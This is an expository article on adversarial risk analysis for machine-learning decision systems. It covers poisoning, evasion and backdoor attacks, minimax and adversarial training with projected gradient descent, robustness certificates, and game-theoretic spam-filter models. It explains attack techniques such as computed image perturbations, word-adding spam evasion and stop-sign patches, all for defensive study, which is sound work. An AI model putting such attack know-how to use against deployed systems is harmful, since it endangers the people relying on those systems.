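# Adversarial risk analysis for decision systems whose learned components can be attacked

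## The decision problem when an opponent can reach the learned parts

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) is a branch of decision analysis, which compares possible actions by the value and probability of their consequences. ARA deals with decisions whose outcome depends partly on an intelligent opponent. The analyst takes the side of one party, models how the opponent might reason, uses that model to assign a probability to each thing the opponent could do, and recommends the action with the best average result for that party. The idea goes back to Bayesian work on games in the early 1980s. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) present ARA as an alternative to classical game theory, useful in areas such as cybersecurity and counterterrorism where opponents conceal what they want and what they know.

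The neighbouring field of adversarial machine learning studies attacks on systems that learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces attacks on learned spam filters to papers from 2004. It traces efficient methods for misleading neural networks, which make small computed changes to an image, to 2013. The field overlaps with adversarial risk analysis wherever a learned model feeds a decision, as when a fraud detector blocks a payment or an object detector triggers a car's brakes. Somebody must decide how to build and use such a system while an opponent may be tampering with it.

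The defender is the person or organisation that makes the choice and bears the losses. The attacker is an opponent who deliberately alters data, models or circumstances to change the defender's decisions. A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour is learned from data, such as a classifier, a forecaster or a trained policy. By convention in this literature, the defender is "she" and the attacker is "he".

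### From sensor to consequence

Before the system makes decisions, somebody collects training data and fits a model to them. In use, a sensor turns the state of the world into an input, such as a camera frame. The model turns the input into a prediction, usually a probability for each possible state, and a decision rule turns the prediction into an action. The action and the true state together produce a consequence. Many systems then store their observations and retrain on them.

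Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, write the middle of this chain as a formula. Let T be the training data, x the input, y the true state and u(y, d) the value to the defender of taking action d when the state is y. The expected utility of d is then

ψ(d | x, T) = Σ u(y, d) · p(y | x, T),

where the sum runs over all possible states y. In words, expected utility is the average value of a choice's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Expected loss is the same average with costs in place of values, and the defender wants it small.

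An attacker can alter two quantities in the formula. Changing the training data from T to T′ is a poisoning attack, and changing the input from x to x′ while the trained model is in use is an evasion attack. A defender who doesn't suspect an attack maximises ψ(d | x′, T′), so the calculation is correct but uses corrupted data. Rios Insua and colleagues show how much this can reduce a model's accuracy. A simple neural network's accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits fell from 99 percent to 62 percent under an attack that took little computation but required full knowledge of the network. A spam filter missed 19 percent of junk mail before senders began adding one harmless-looking word to each message, and about 50 percent afterwards, though the results varied widely across repeated trials. Its false alarms did not change, because the senders had no reason to alter legitimate mail.

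*Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) attributes the unaware defender's mistake to conditioning on the wrong variable. She uses p(y | X = x′), the probability of each state given that the world produced x′, but she needs p(y | X′ = x′), the probability given that she received x′ after someone may have altered it. She can estimate the first from ordinary training data. The second also requires a belief about how the attacker behaves, which she cannot get from clean data alone.

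### What attackers want, know and can do

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal. An integrity violation gets the model to output what the attacker wants, such as "legitimate" for a stolen card. An availability breakdown makes the service too slow or too inaccurate to rely on, and a privacy compromise extracts information about the training data or the model. An integrity violation moves a particular decision in the direction the attacker chose, while an availability breakdown forces the defender to use whatever fallback she has, which has its own drawbacks. A privacy compromise may not change any decision immediately, but it can make a later integrity attack easier.

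Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of the internals but may be able to send queries and see the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know a model's architecture but not its parameters. Rios Insua and colleagues think attackers almost never have perfect knowledge unless they are insiders, and Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box tests mainly as a way to test a system against the worst possible attacker. But Vassilev and colleagues also report that recent methods can mislead a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries, and that an attacker can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the result against the real target. A defender who relies on secrecy therefore has to consider how much effort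 an attacker would need to learn what is hidden.

Attackers also differ in capability, meaning which links in the chain they can touch. Evasion requires control over inputs in use, and it can be crude. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks used by US state workforce agencies, with masks, deepfakes, or pictures or videos of someone else. Poisoning requires control over some of the training data, and sometimes over their labels. A backdoor attack requires control over both training data and inputs in use, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and shows it to the model later. Vassilev and colleagues also include attackers who directly alter the model's parameters, or the source code of the learning algorithm or a library it depends on.

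All of these capabilities work through the data or the software, but Rios Insua and colleagues point out two more that do not. A structural attacker changes the process itself, for example by sending so much spam that its share of all mail is no longer what the filter's designers assumed. A parallel attacker, such as a rival firm, makes decisions alongside the defender, and each side's losses depend on what both do. One opponent may do all of this at once by flooding the mailbox, disguising some of the messages, and running a competing business. Hardening only the classifier does not address the flood of spam or the rival's business decisions.

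### Two decision-makers in one diagram

An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. A square is a decision, a circle is a chance event, and a hexagon is the value someone places on the result. An arrow into a square means that the decision maker already knows what is at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a circle or a hexagon means that the node at its tail influences it. Banks et al. and Rios Insua et al. use a two-agent version, which gives each side its own squares and hexagons and lets the two sides share circles.

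The simplest useful case has a square for the defender's choice d, a square for the attack a, one shared circle for the outcome s, and a hexagon for each side. Arrows run from both squares to the circle and from the circle to both hexagons. If an arrow also runs from d to a, the attacker sees the defender's choice before acting. Without that arrow, neither side sees the other's choice before acting. Adding a circle that only the defender can observe, such as one for the exact parameters of her model, represents an attacker who knows only part of the system. Rios Insua and colleagues match these three drawings to white-box, black-box and grey-box attacks respectively. The match is loose, because a black-box attacker with query access learns something about the defender's choice before he acts.

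Seen from the defender's chair, the attacker's square is just another circle: something she does not control and cannot foresee with certainty. Her expected utility for choice d becomes

Σ u(d, a, s) · p(s | d, a) · π(a | d),

where the sum runs over all attacks a and outcomes s, and π(a | d) is her probability that he will choose attack a when she has chosen d. She can work out u by examining her own preferences, and p(s | d, a) is the business of ordinary risk analysis. Banks and colleagues call the probability of the attack the hardest quantity to obtain in practice, and most of the disagreement in the field is about how to obtain it or how to do without it.

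Game theory avoids the difficulty by assuming common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, knows that the other knows, and so on indefinitely. When the attacker moves second, the defender needs to know more than he does. She must know his gains and probabilities to work out his reply, while he has seen her action and need not know the reasons for it. Banks and colleagues give an everyday case in which the assumption fails. In an auction with three bidders, two may hold different, undisclosed opinions about what the item is worth to the third. Rios Insua and colleagues find the assumption even less believable in security, where attackers deliberately conceal information. Banks and colleagues concede that none of the usual complaints against game theory is decisive.

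### Why error rate and loss come apart

The taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues measures risk by the extent of a threat and the severity of the outcome. A model's error rate under attack measures only part of the threat's extent and doesn't measure the severity of the outcome.

Some classification errors are more serious than others. A cost matrix lists the cost of predicting each class when another is the true one, and a cost-sensitive classifier picks the class with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable class. If classifying a malignant tumour as benign costs 200 and the reverse costs 5, the classifier should predict "benign" only when the probability that the tumour is benign exceeds 200/205, or about 97.6 percent.

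Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, tested costs of this kind on 50,000 photographs. They labelled 100 of 1,000 image classes "sensitive" and set the cost of mistaking a sensitive object for an ordinary one at 200, and of every other mistake at 5 or less. They then attacked a classifier that had already undergone adversarial training (fitting to the most damaging permitted perturbations of its training data). An attack that pushed images towards random wrong labels left accuracy at 57.0 percent and produced an average cost of 8.44. An attack aimed at the defender's costs produced a higher average cost, 13.94, but left accuracy at 60.1 percent, so it would seem the milder attack if judged by accuracy alone.

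In the same experiment, the defender could keep the same network but choose the class with the lowest expected cost instead of the most likely class. Under the cost-directed attack, this change reduced accuracy to 49.2 percent but also reduced the average cost to 3.50. Hartnett and colleagues say that they picked the costs more or less arbitrarily, so the figures show that ranking by accuracy and ranking by cost can give opposite orders, but not how often this happens. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) accounts for costs during training, using a cost matrix to make the model more robust against harmful misclassifications.

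An attack's effect on the decision also depends on the components downstream of the one attacked. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs from object detectors would make a car run the sign. They measured detection rates on a real road and fed them into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking. The strongest attack had an average success rate of 71.2 percent against its detector, but the car stopped in every run. Part of the explanation is that the average covers distances up to 45 metres, and beyond 20 metres this detector missed even the untouched sign. At closer range, the car detected the sign often enough to be tracking it before it had to brake.

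Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks with the whole car in mind. Against the same detector at 25 miles per hour, the redesigned attack succeeded 87.8 percent of the time on average and caused a violation in all ten runs. Against a newer detector it succeeded only 62.3 percent of the time, less often than the earlier attack that had done no harm. It caused no violations at 25 miles per hour, but it caused them in 80 percent of runs at 30 and in every run at 35. At the same error rate, the car's speed, which the defender chooses, determined whether violations occurred in none of the runs or all of them. These were simulations of a single driving pipeline with ten runs per setting, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

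A prediction can also be wrong without changing the decision. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, studies systems that predict unknown costs and then optimise against the predictions. One test problem is to find the lowest-cost path across a map from the predicted cost of crossing each cell. If an attacker doubles the predicted cost of a swamp far from the chosen path, the prediction becomes less accurate but the path stays the same. The damage to the decision is measured by regret, which is the true cost of the chosen path minus the true cost of the best one. Farhat therefore distinguishes the robustness of the prediction from the robustness of the decision's quality, and directs a separate attack at each. When several decisions tie for best, the quality of a model's decisions may be robust even if its predictions vary widely.

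*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) shows that, under regularity conditions and as long as the same constraints stay binding, the gradient of regret depends only on the part of the prediction error that lies in directions where the decision can still move. An attacker with a limited budget would therefore aim to corrupt that part.

Recent work on testing has begun to trace an attack's effects through the whole decision system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a reason to run attacks on real hardware, with the vehicle reacting to its own sensors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators explicitly link the model's prediction to the selected action, any intervention and the recovery afterwards, and check whether an attacker can adapt to the intervention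 or survive a reset.

### A small example

A defender observes an approaching object by camera and radar and must decide how to respond. She can act at once on an image classifier alone, act on a fused estimate that combines the image and radar reports, or wait for a human to confirm what the object is. The attacker can do nothing, tamper with the image channel, or tamper with both the image and radar channels. The losses below are in arbitrary units and do not come from a real system.

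| Defender's choice | No attack | Image channel attacked | Image and radar attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier alone | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Fused image and radar | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Wait for human confirmation | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Acting on the classifier is the fastest option and has the lowest loss when there is no attack. Fusion has a slightly higher loss but still performs well if only the image is false. Waiting has a high loss in every case, but little can increase it.

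The attacker acts after seeing which option the defender has chosen. His gain is how much the attack increases the defender's loss from that option, minus what the attack costs him. Tampering with the image channel costs 3, and tampering with both channels costs about 15, a figure the defender can only estimate.

A defender who ignores the attacker reads only the first column. She compares 2, 4 and 9, picks the classifier alone, and expects to lose 2. For the attacker, attacking the image then brings 20 − 2 − 3 = 15, attacking both channels brings about 20 − 2 − 15 = 3, and doing nothing brings 0, so he attacks the image and she loses 20.

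She would do better to treat tampering as a hazard like fog, which spoils the image with some fixed probability p. The classifier alone then has an expected loss of 2 + 18p and fusion has 4 + 2p, so fusion is better when p exceeds one in eight. But the attacker's action, unlike fog, depends on her choice. *Towards Safe World Models* makes the related point that, in testing, robustness to random corruption is no evidence of robustness to an adversary who adapts. The defender needs a way to account for a p that changes with the option she picks, and there are four main positions on how to do this.

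- She can prepare for the worst case, by choosing the option whose largest loss over all the attacks she considers possible is smallest.
- She can assume common knowledge and predict the attacker by equilibrium, choosing the option that serves her best once he has made his own best reply.
- She can use adversarial risk analysis, which means modelling his decision under uncertainty to obtain an attack forecast (her probabilities for his actions, given what he can observe) and minimising her expected loss under that forecast.
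- She can decline to trust any single forecast, and choose an option that remains acceptable under every attacker model in a set she is unwilling to narrow further.

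## Preparing for the worst case with robust optimisation

A defender who prepares for the worst case follows the minimax rule, which selects the option with the smallest worst-case loss. That worst-case loss is the most she can lose if the attacker keeps to the attacks she has listed. She does not need to know what he wants, what he believes or how likely he is to strike, so a wrong guess about his motives cannot raise this limit.

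As a formula, the defender solves

min over d in D of [ max over a in A of L(d, a) ],

where D is the set of her options, L(d, a) is her loss from option d under attack a, and A is the uncertainty set, the collection of attacks or circumstances against which her decision must hold.

The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions around this worst-case rule in the 1940s and set it out in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He treated the choice of a statistical procedure as a game against nature, in which the statistician guards against the least favourable state of the world. Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski made the idea a practical branch of optimisation, beginning with *Robust Convex Optimization* (1998). They studied planning problems in which the planner knows only that the data lie in some set, and required a plan to satisfy its constraints for every value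 in that set. For many problems and suitably shaped sets, such as ellipsoids, they showed that a computer can still find the best plan efficiently. The same mathematics applies when the uncertainty comes from a deliberate attacker rather than from nature or measurement error.

In the example of the approaching object, the largest loss is 20 for the image classifier alone, 18 for the fused image and radar estimate, and 10 for human confirmation. The minimax defender therefore waits for the human and can lose at most 10 under any attack, so her expected loss is also at most 10, whatever the probabilities of the attacks. No other option, or random choice among the options, can guarantee a smaller loss, because every option loses at least 10 when the attacker has tampered with both channels.

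In exchange for this guarantee, she accepts a larger loss on quiet days, when waiting is the worst of her options. Her choice also depends on what she included in the set. If she had left out the attack on both channels, the largest losses would have been 20, 6 and 9, and she would have chosen fusion under the same rule.

### The worst case for a linear classifier

An attacker can alter each input to a learned classifier by any amount up to some limit, so there are too many possible attacks to list in a table. For a linear classifier, though, a short calculation finds the worst one. Such a classifier computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, from the inputs xᵢ and learned weights wᵢ, and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. Let y be the true class. The margin m is y times the score, so it is positive when the classifier is right.

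Suppose the attacker can add to each input an amount δᵢ between −e and e. The margin becomes

m + y · (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …).

He controls each term separately. The most he can do with input i is to move it by the full e in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by e·|wᵢ|. If he does this to every input, the margin falls to

m − e · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

With weights of 2 and −1, the absolute weights sum to 3, so the attacker can reduce the margin by up to 3e. If the margin is 1.2, an attacker with e = 0.3 can remove 0.9, leaving 0.3, and the prediction is still correct. At e = 0.5 the attacker can remove 1.5, which brings the margin to −0.3 and flips the prediction. The margin reaches zero at e = 1.2/3 = 0.4.

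The shape of the uncertainty set matters as well as its size. If the limit applied to the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared δᵢ) rather than to each input separately, the relevant quantity would be the length of the weight vector, √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, and the prediction would stay the same for changes up to a length of about 0.54.

The formula also shows why tiny changes to an image can do harm. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If the weights average 0.01 in absolute value, their absolute values sum to about 31. Moving every input by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale, can therefore lower the margin by nearly 1.

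A defender can train a linear model directly against this attack by replacing each margin in the training loss with its worst-case value. The loss then penalises large weights even when they fit the data well. Suppose one input is on average 0.02 higher in one class than in the other, and the attacker can move it by 0.03. The input helps to classify untouched data, but the attacker can more than reverse the difference. A model trained for the worst case gives such an input little weight and so loses some accuracy when nobody is attacking.

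### Adversarial training

Adversarial training applies the same idea to neural networks. The defender chooses the network's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over permitted δ of loss(θ; x + δ, y) ].

She takes the worst case over the attacker's changes but an average over the examples, so the method is pessimistic about the attacker and uses ordinary statistics for everything else. No simple formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network. The standard method, which Rios Insua and colleagues trace to a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues, approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD):

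1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the permitted distance of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change to each input raises the loss.
3. Move every input a small step in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the permitted set. If the limit is e per input, this means cutting off any change larger than e.
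5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update θ to lower the loss on the altered example.

A single large enough step would suffice for the linear classifier, since the harmful direction never changes. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so the attack needs several smaller steps and may still miss the worst point. More steps make a better attack, but each one adds computation to training. The four ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with only three PGD steps per example, while the test of their robustness used 100.

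### Empirical defences and certificates

That gap between training and testing arises because adversarial training only approximates the inner maximum. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out, this means that training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. A small lower bound does not limit how large the true loss can be. The defender can measure how the network performs against known attacks, but she cannot conclude that no better attack exists. The paper describes a recurring pattern in which researchers propose a defence, show that it withstands existing attacks, and then see stronger or merely better-tuned attacks weaken it.

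Training on one kind of attack can also overfit a model to that kind, as *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes. Evaluators therefore use AutoAttack, now the standard test, which combines four attacks. It makes overstated claims of robustness less likely, but a model's accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst permitted change.

A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input within a given radius can alter the model's prediction, including changes that no existing attack would find. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are different properties. A network may be hard to fool even if no one can prove it, while a linear classifier always has an exact certificate, though its radius may be tiny. In the example above, the certified radius is 0.4, the threshold between safe and unsafe values of e.

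For a neural network, finding the exact radius is much harder. Deciding whether any permitted change flips the prediction of a common type of network is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by running the network on many noisy copies of the input and taking a majority vote. The certified radius grows with the margin of the vote. But the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and the repeated runs make each prediction take a lot of computation.

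Another approach limits how sensitive the network can be. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the defender knows L for the network's scores and measures changes by their total length, then

certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

The √2 allows for the highest score falling while the runner-up rises. With scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and L = 1, the radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.5. The certificate needs only the one run of the network that produced the prediction, with no search.

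A small L is hard to obtain. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid value, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, which makes the certificates useless. Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, and train them to keep the top two scores far apart. This excludes some popular designs, including standard transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

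A robustness certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a certified prediction can still be confidently wrong. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate at the stated radius. Unlike accuracy under attack, this figure is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

### The cost in clean accuracy

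*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs) of 186 robust image classifiers with that of ordinary models. The robust classifiers come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports certified results for networks with up to two billion parameters and Lipschitz constants of at most 1. The table gives the most robust models in *VanillaBench* and the best *LipNeXt* results at three settings. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

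| Images and source | Permitted change | Evidence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bunzel | 8/255 per input | AutoAttack | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, Bunzel | 8/255 per input | AutoAttack | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, Bunzel | 4/255 per input | AutoAttack | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues | 36/255 total length | Certificate | 92.7% | 81.7% |
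| ImageNet, Hu and colleagues | 36/255 total length | Certificate | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, Hu and colleagues | 1 total length | Certificate | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, so later models may do better. The table also doesn't show that certificates beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10, because the two rows use different uncertainty sets. One set lets an attacker change every input by up to 8/255. Changing all 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount produces a total length of about 1.74, more than twelve times the 36/255 that Hu and colleagues allow. But their limit lets an attacker change a single input by 36/255, which the 8/255 limit forbids.

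The best ordinary models reach 99.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 91.0 percent on ImageNet, so the most robust models trail them by 5.9 and 12.2 points. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared the robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture, the average loss was 8.5 points. The certified networks lose more accuracy. In the ImageNet results of Hu and colleagues, clean accuracy falls from 57.0 percent at the smaller radius to 41.0 percent at the larger one. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. Bunzel cites one theoretical analysis that finds the trade-off inherent and other researchers who claim to reconcile accuracy with robustness, and concludes that newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

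Whether robust training is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks happen, which the minimax rule leaves out. Suppose that the best ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong and that all errors are equally harmful. The robust model then makes fewer errors overall once attackers have altered more than about 7 percent of the images on CIFAR-10, or about 16 percent on ImageNet. When nearly all customers are honest, the attack rate for a fraud detector could be well below either figure, though a missed fraud may cost far more than a false alarm.

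### Bounding the risk from the training data

Certificates concern one input at a time. A defender may instead want a bound on how often an attack would succeed across all the cases she will meet, without setting data aside for testing. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) obtain such a bound in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* with the scenario approach, which uses the same sampled data to make decisions and to judge their reliability.

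The main case is a model that predicts a band of values. Given inputs u, the model predicts that the output y will lie within a distance γ of w·u + b. The user surrounds each data point with an attack region A, which contains every altered version of the point that she wants the band to cover. The adversarial risk is the probability that a new point's region lies at least partly outside the band, so that some attack within the region would make the prediction fail.

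To make the model robust, the user places a few altered copies of each training point in the calculation and minimises

γ + τ‖w‖² + ρ · (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_N),

where N is the number of training points and ξᵢ is how far the worst copy of point i falls outside the band. The first term favours a narrow band, the second favours small weights, and the third penalises points left outside. The copies are finite in number, but the risk bound still covers the whole region A.

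The bound depends on a count, s, which Campi and colleagues call the adversarial complexity. It includes every training point whose attack region extends beyond the band and every point with a copy exactly on the band's edge. The points with copies on the edge are counted because they determined its position, so their number reflects how closely the band has adapted to its data. A theorem uses s and N to give lower and upper limits on the adversarial risk. Both limits approach s/N as N grows.

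Campi and colleagues tested robust optimisation on NASA flight data from a remotely piloted, 5.5 percent scale model aircraft that pilots repeatedly stalled. They predicted lift from two angles describing the aircraft's orientation in the airflow. They drew 1,350 training points from twelve flights and used the differences between supposedly identical flights to set the size of the attack region. An ordinary prediction band had a complexity of 108 and an adversarial risk between 4.8 and 12.0 percent. A robust band, trained with 15 altered copies of each point, had a complexity of 14 and an adversarial risk between 0.20 and 2.93 percent. However, the robust band was 18 percent wider, which made its predictions less precise.

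Campi and colleagues then checked the bounds on four further flights. The ordinary band missed 1.92 percent of the new points and the robust band missed 0.34 percent. Since an attacker would choose the worst version of each point, the researchers multiplied these rates by four to roughly approximate that choice. The results, 7.6 and 1.36 percent, fell within the bounds. The researchers admit that the multiplication is improvised, and no attacker took part, so this checks the calculation more than it checks security.

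The theorem rests on four conditions:

- The training points are independent draws from one distribution, and new cases come from that distribution before the attacker alters them. The user doesn't need to know the distribution.
- The training problem is convex, which means roughly that it has a single valley, so the solver cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Deep networks do not satisfy this condition, though Campi and colleagues expect newer results on non-convex problems to extend the method.
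- Points do not pile up exactly on the edge of the band. This is a mild condition for continuous outputs but harder to secure for class labels.
- The user has chosen the attack region. If some of the altered copies used in training lie outside that region, the theorem gives only the upper limit.

The limits can also fail if the training sample is unrepresentative by chance. The user sets the permitted probability of this, which was one in 10,000 for the flight data. An attacker who changes which cases arrive, like the spammer who floods a mailbox, breaks the first condition. Campi and colleagues give a further bound for distributions that shift by no more than a known distance, an idea that leads towards distributionally robust methods. The theory covers poisoning only where the attacker alters every training point by a fixed rule and within a known distance.

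### Attacks outside the uncertainty set

A guarantee over a set of attacks does not cover attacks outside that set. Most work on image classifiers limits the size of the change to each pixel, largely because the resulting sets are easy to define and calculate with. A real attacker may instead put a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels completely. Rios Insua and colleagues cite calls for researchers to move away from such limits towards more realistic attacks, including printed patches. In the small example, a defender who overlooked the attack on both channels would choose fusion, believing that she could lose at most 6, but would lose 18 if that attack occurred.

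Enlarging the set of attacks helps only up to a point, because the minimax rule gives the defender no advice if she assumes a powerful enough attacker. Suppose she adds an attack that deceives the human as well as both sensors and causes her a loss of 20 whichever option she has chosen. All three options then have a worst case of 20, so the rule can no longer rank them.

Campi and colleagues suggest a more useful approach, in which the user keeps the decision fixed and varies the attack region. She scales the region up or down, recalculates the risk limits each time, and looks for the attack strength at which the risk becomes intolerable or suddenly jumps. This tells her how wrong her assumption about the attacker's strength could be before it mattered. However, scaling a region keeps its shape, so the test would not reveal a weakness to stickers if the original region contained only faint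 changes to every pixel. The theory allows regions of other shapes, but someone has to think of which ones to test.

The objection is stronger against adversarial training than against certificates. A certificate covers every change within its radius, so the defender has to anticipate only how far the attacker can alter the input. With adversarial training, she also relies on her own attack algorithm to have found the changes that matter, and an attacker with a better algorithm can defeat her using other changes from the same set.

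### What an attack costs the attacker

A minimax calculation includes the defender's losses but not the attacker's costs, so it treats an attack that would take him years the same as one he could carry out in an afternoon. In the example, human confirmation is the minimax choice because fusion could lose 18, but fusion loses that much only if the attacker tampers with both channels. That attack would raise the defender's loss from fusion by 14 and cost the attacker about 15, so he would be slightly worse off for making it. By choosing human confirmation, the defender loses 9 instead of 4 whenever nobody attacks, in order to protect herself against an attack that he apparently has no reason to make.

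One reply is that the attacker's cost of 15 is only her estimate. If the true cost is 13, attacking is worthwhile for him and fusion leads to a loss of 18. His gain may also differ from her loss, since he may want publicity or revenge, or may be working for someone who covers his costs. None of these errors changes the minimax answer, which is an advantage when an error of two units in one estimate would reverse the attacker's decision.

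Another reply is that the defender can account for costs by including in the uncertainty set only attacks that the attacker has the means to carry out. If she is confident that he cannot spend more than 10, she removes the attack on both channels and the rule selects fusion. This is a crude use of cost information because it gives full weight to every attack within his budget, however much it costs, and ignores every attack beyond it. His budget also determines only which attacks he can afford, not which would be worth their cost to him.

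Comparing fusion with waiting shows how pessimistic the minimax rule is. If the only possibilities are no attack and an attack on both channels, and the second has probability p, fusion has an expected loss of 4 + 14p and waiting has 9 + p. Waiting is better only when p exceeds 5/13, or about 38 percent. A defender who has no idea whether p is above that figure, or who could not survive a loss of 18, has good reason to wait. If she has evidence that attacks on both channels are expensive and rare, she can use it under the minimax rule only by removing the attack from the set entirely.

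## Predicting the attacker by equilibrium

Game theorists object to any forecast that treats the attacker's behaviour as fixed, because an attacker who adapts will respond to the defence. Suppose the defender in the small example has seen no tampering for a year, forecasts none, and acts on the image classifier alone. The attacker can now gain 15 by attacking the image, so her forecast fails because she acted on it. If she instead forecasts an image attack and moves to fusion, that attack would lose him 1, so he stops, and the new forecast fails too. An equilibrium forecast avoids this problem because each side's strategy is a best reply to the other's, so neither side has a reason to depart from the forecast even if both know it.

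### Adversarial classification

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) brought this reasoning to machine learning, with spam filtering as the test case. Existing methods handled data that drift over time, but they did not let the drift depend on the classifier. In the paper's game, the defender gains or loses according to how she classifies each message. The spammer gains when spam gets through, loses some utility with every change he makes, and can alter only his own messages.

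A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a special case, where every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible, but they set the general problem aside as intractable. With only five yes-or-no features there are 32 possible messages and 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to classify them. They worked out a single round of replies instead:

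1. The defender trains an ordinary naive Bayes filter. It gives each word a score according to how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, and flags messages whose total exceeds a threshold.
2. The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring a flagged message below the threshold. If the message is 3 points over and each added harmless word takes off 1.2, he needs three words. He adds them only if they cost him less than he gains from delivery.
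3. The defender works out how he would disguise each message. When she receives x′, she replaces the ordinary probability of x′ given spam with the sum of p(x | spam) over every original x that he would send as x′. She then classifies as before.

Among 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the adversary-aware filter missed 164. These figures are close to a best case for the method, because the simulated spammer followed exactly the procedure assumed in the adversary-aware filter's design.

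Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep replying to each other. When the spammer could add words, the exchange never settled. Words that made spam look harmless in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they looked harmless again. The small example cycles in the same way if each side answers the other's last move. The defender uses the classifier alone, the attacker responds with an image attack, the defender switches to fusion, the attacker stops attacking, and the defender returns to the classifier alone. Repeated best replies can therefore fail to find an equilibrium, even when one exists.

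### Committing first

A Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, fixes the order of moves. A leader commits to an action, and a follower sees it before choosing his own. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, make the defender the leader, because a spammer can probe a filter before he writes his messages. She chooses the model's weights w, he chooses altered data X′, and she solves

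min over w of [ max over X′ in R(w) of defender's cost(w, X′) ],

where R(w) is the set of alterations X′ that minimise the attacker's own cost(w, X′).

This is a bilevel optimisation, in which she has to solve his problem to evaluate any w. The maximum means that if several replies suit him equally well, she plans for the one that gives her the largest loss. He minimises the sum of his loss from the filter's output and a penalty, weighted by a coefficient ρ, for changing the data.

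Bilevel problems are hard in general, even when every formula is linear. Brückner and Scheffer found a class in which the attacker's reply has a simple form, because he moves each message along the weight vector. In the simplest version, his loss is the spam score itself and all messages count equally. He then replaces x with x − w/ρ, which lowers the score by the squared length of w divided by ρ. With weights of 2 and −1, the squared length is 5, so the score falls by 0.5 when ρ is 10 and by 0.25 when ρ is 20. If the defender doubles her weights, the score of any given message doubles, but the drop the attacker causes at ρ = 10 quadruples to 2. A defender who anticipates him therefore has a reason to keep her weights small.

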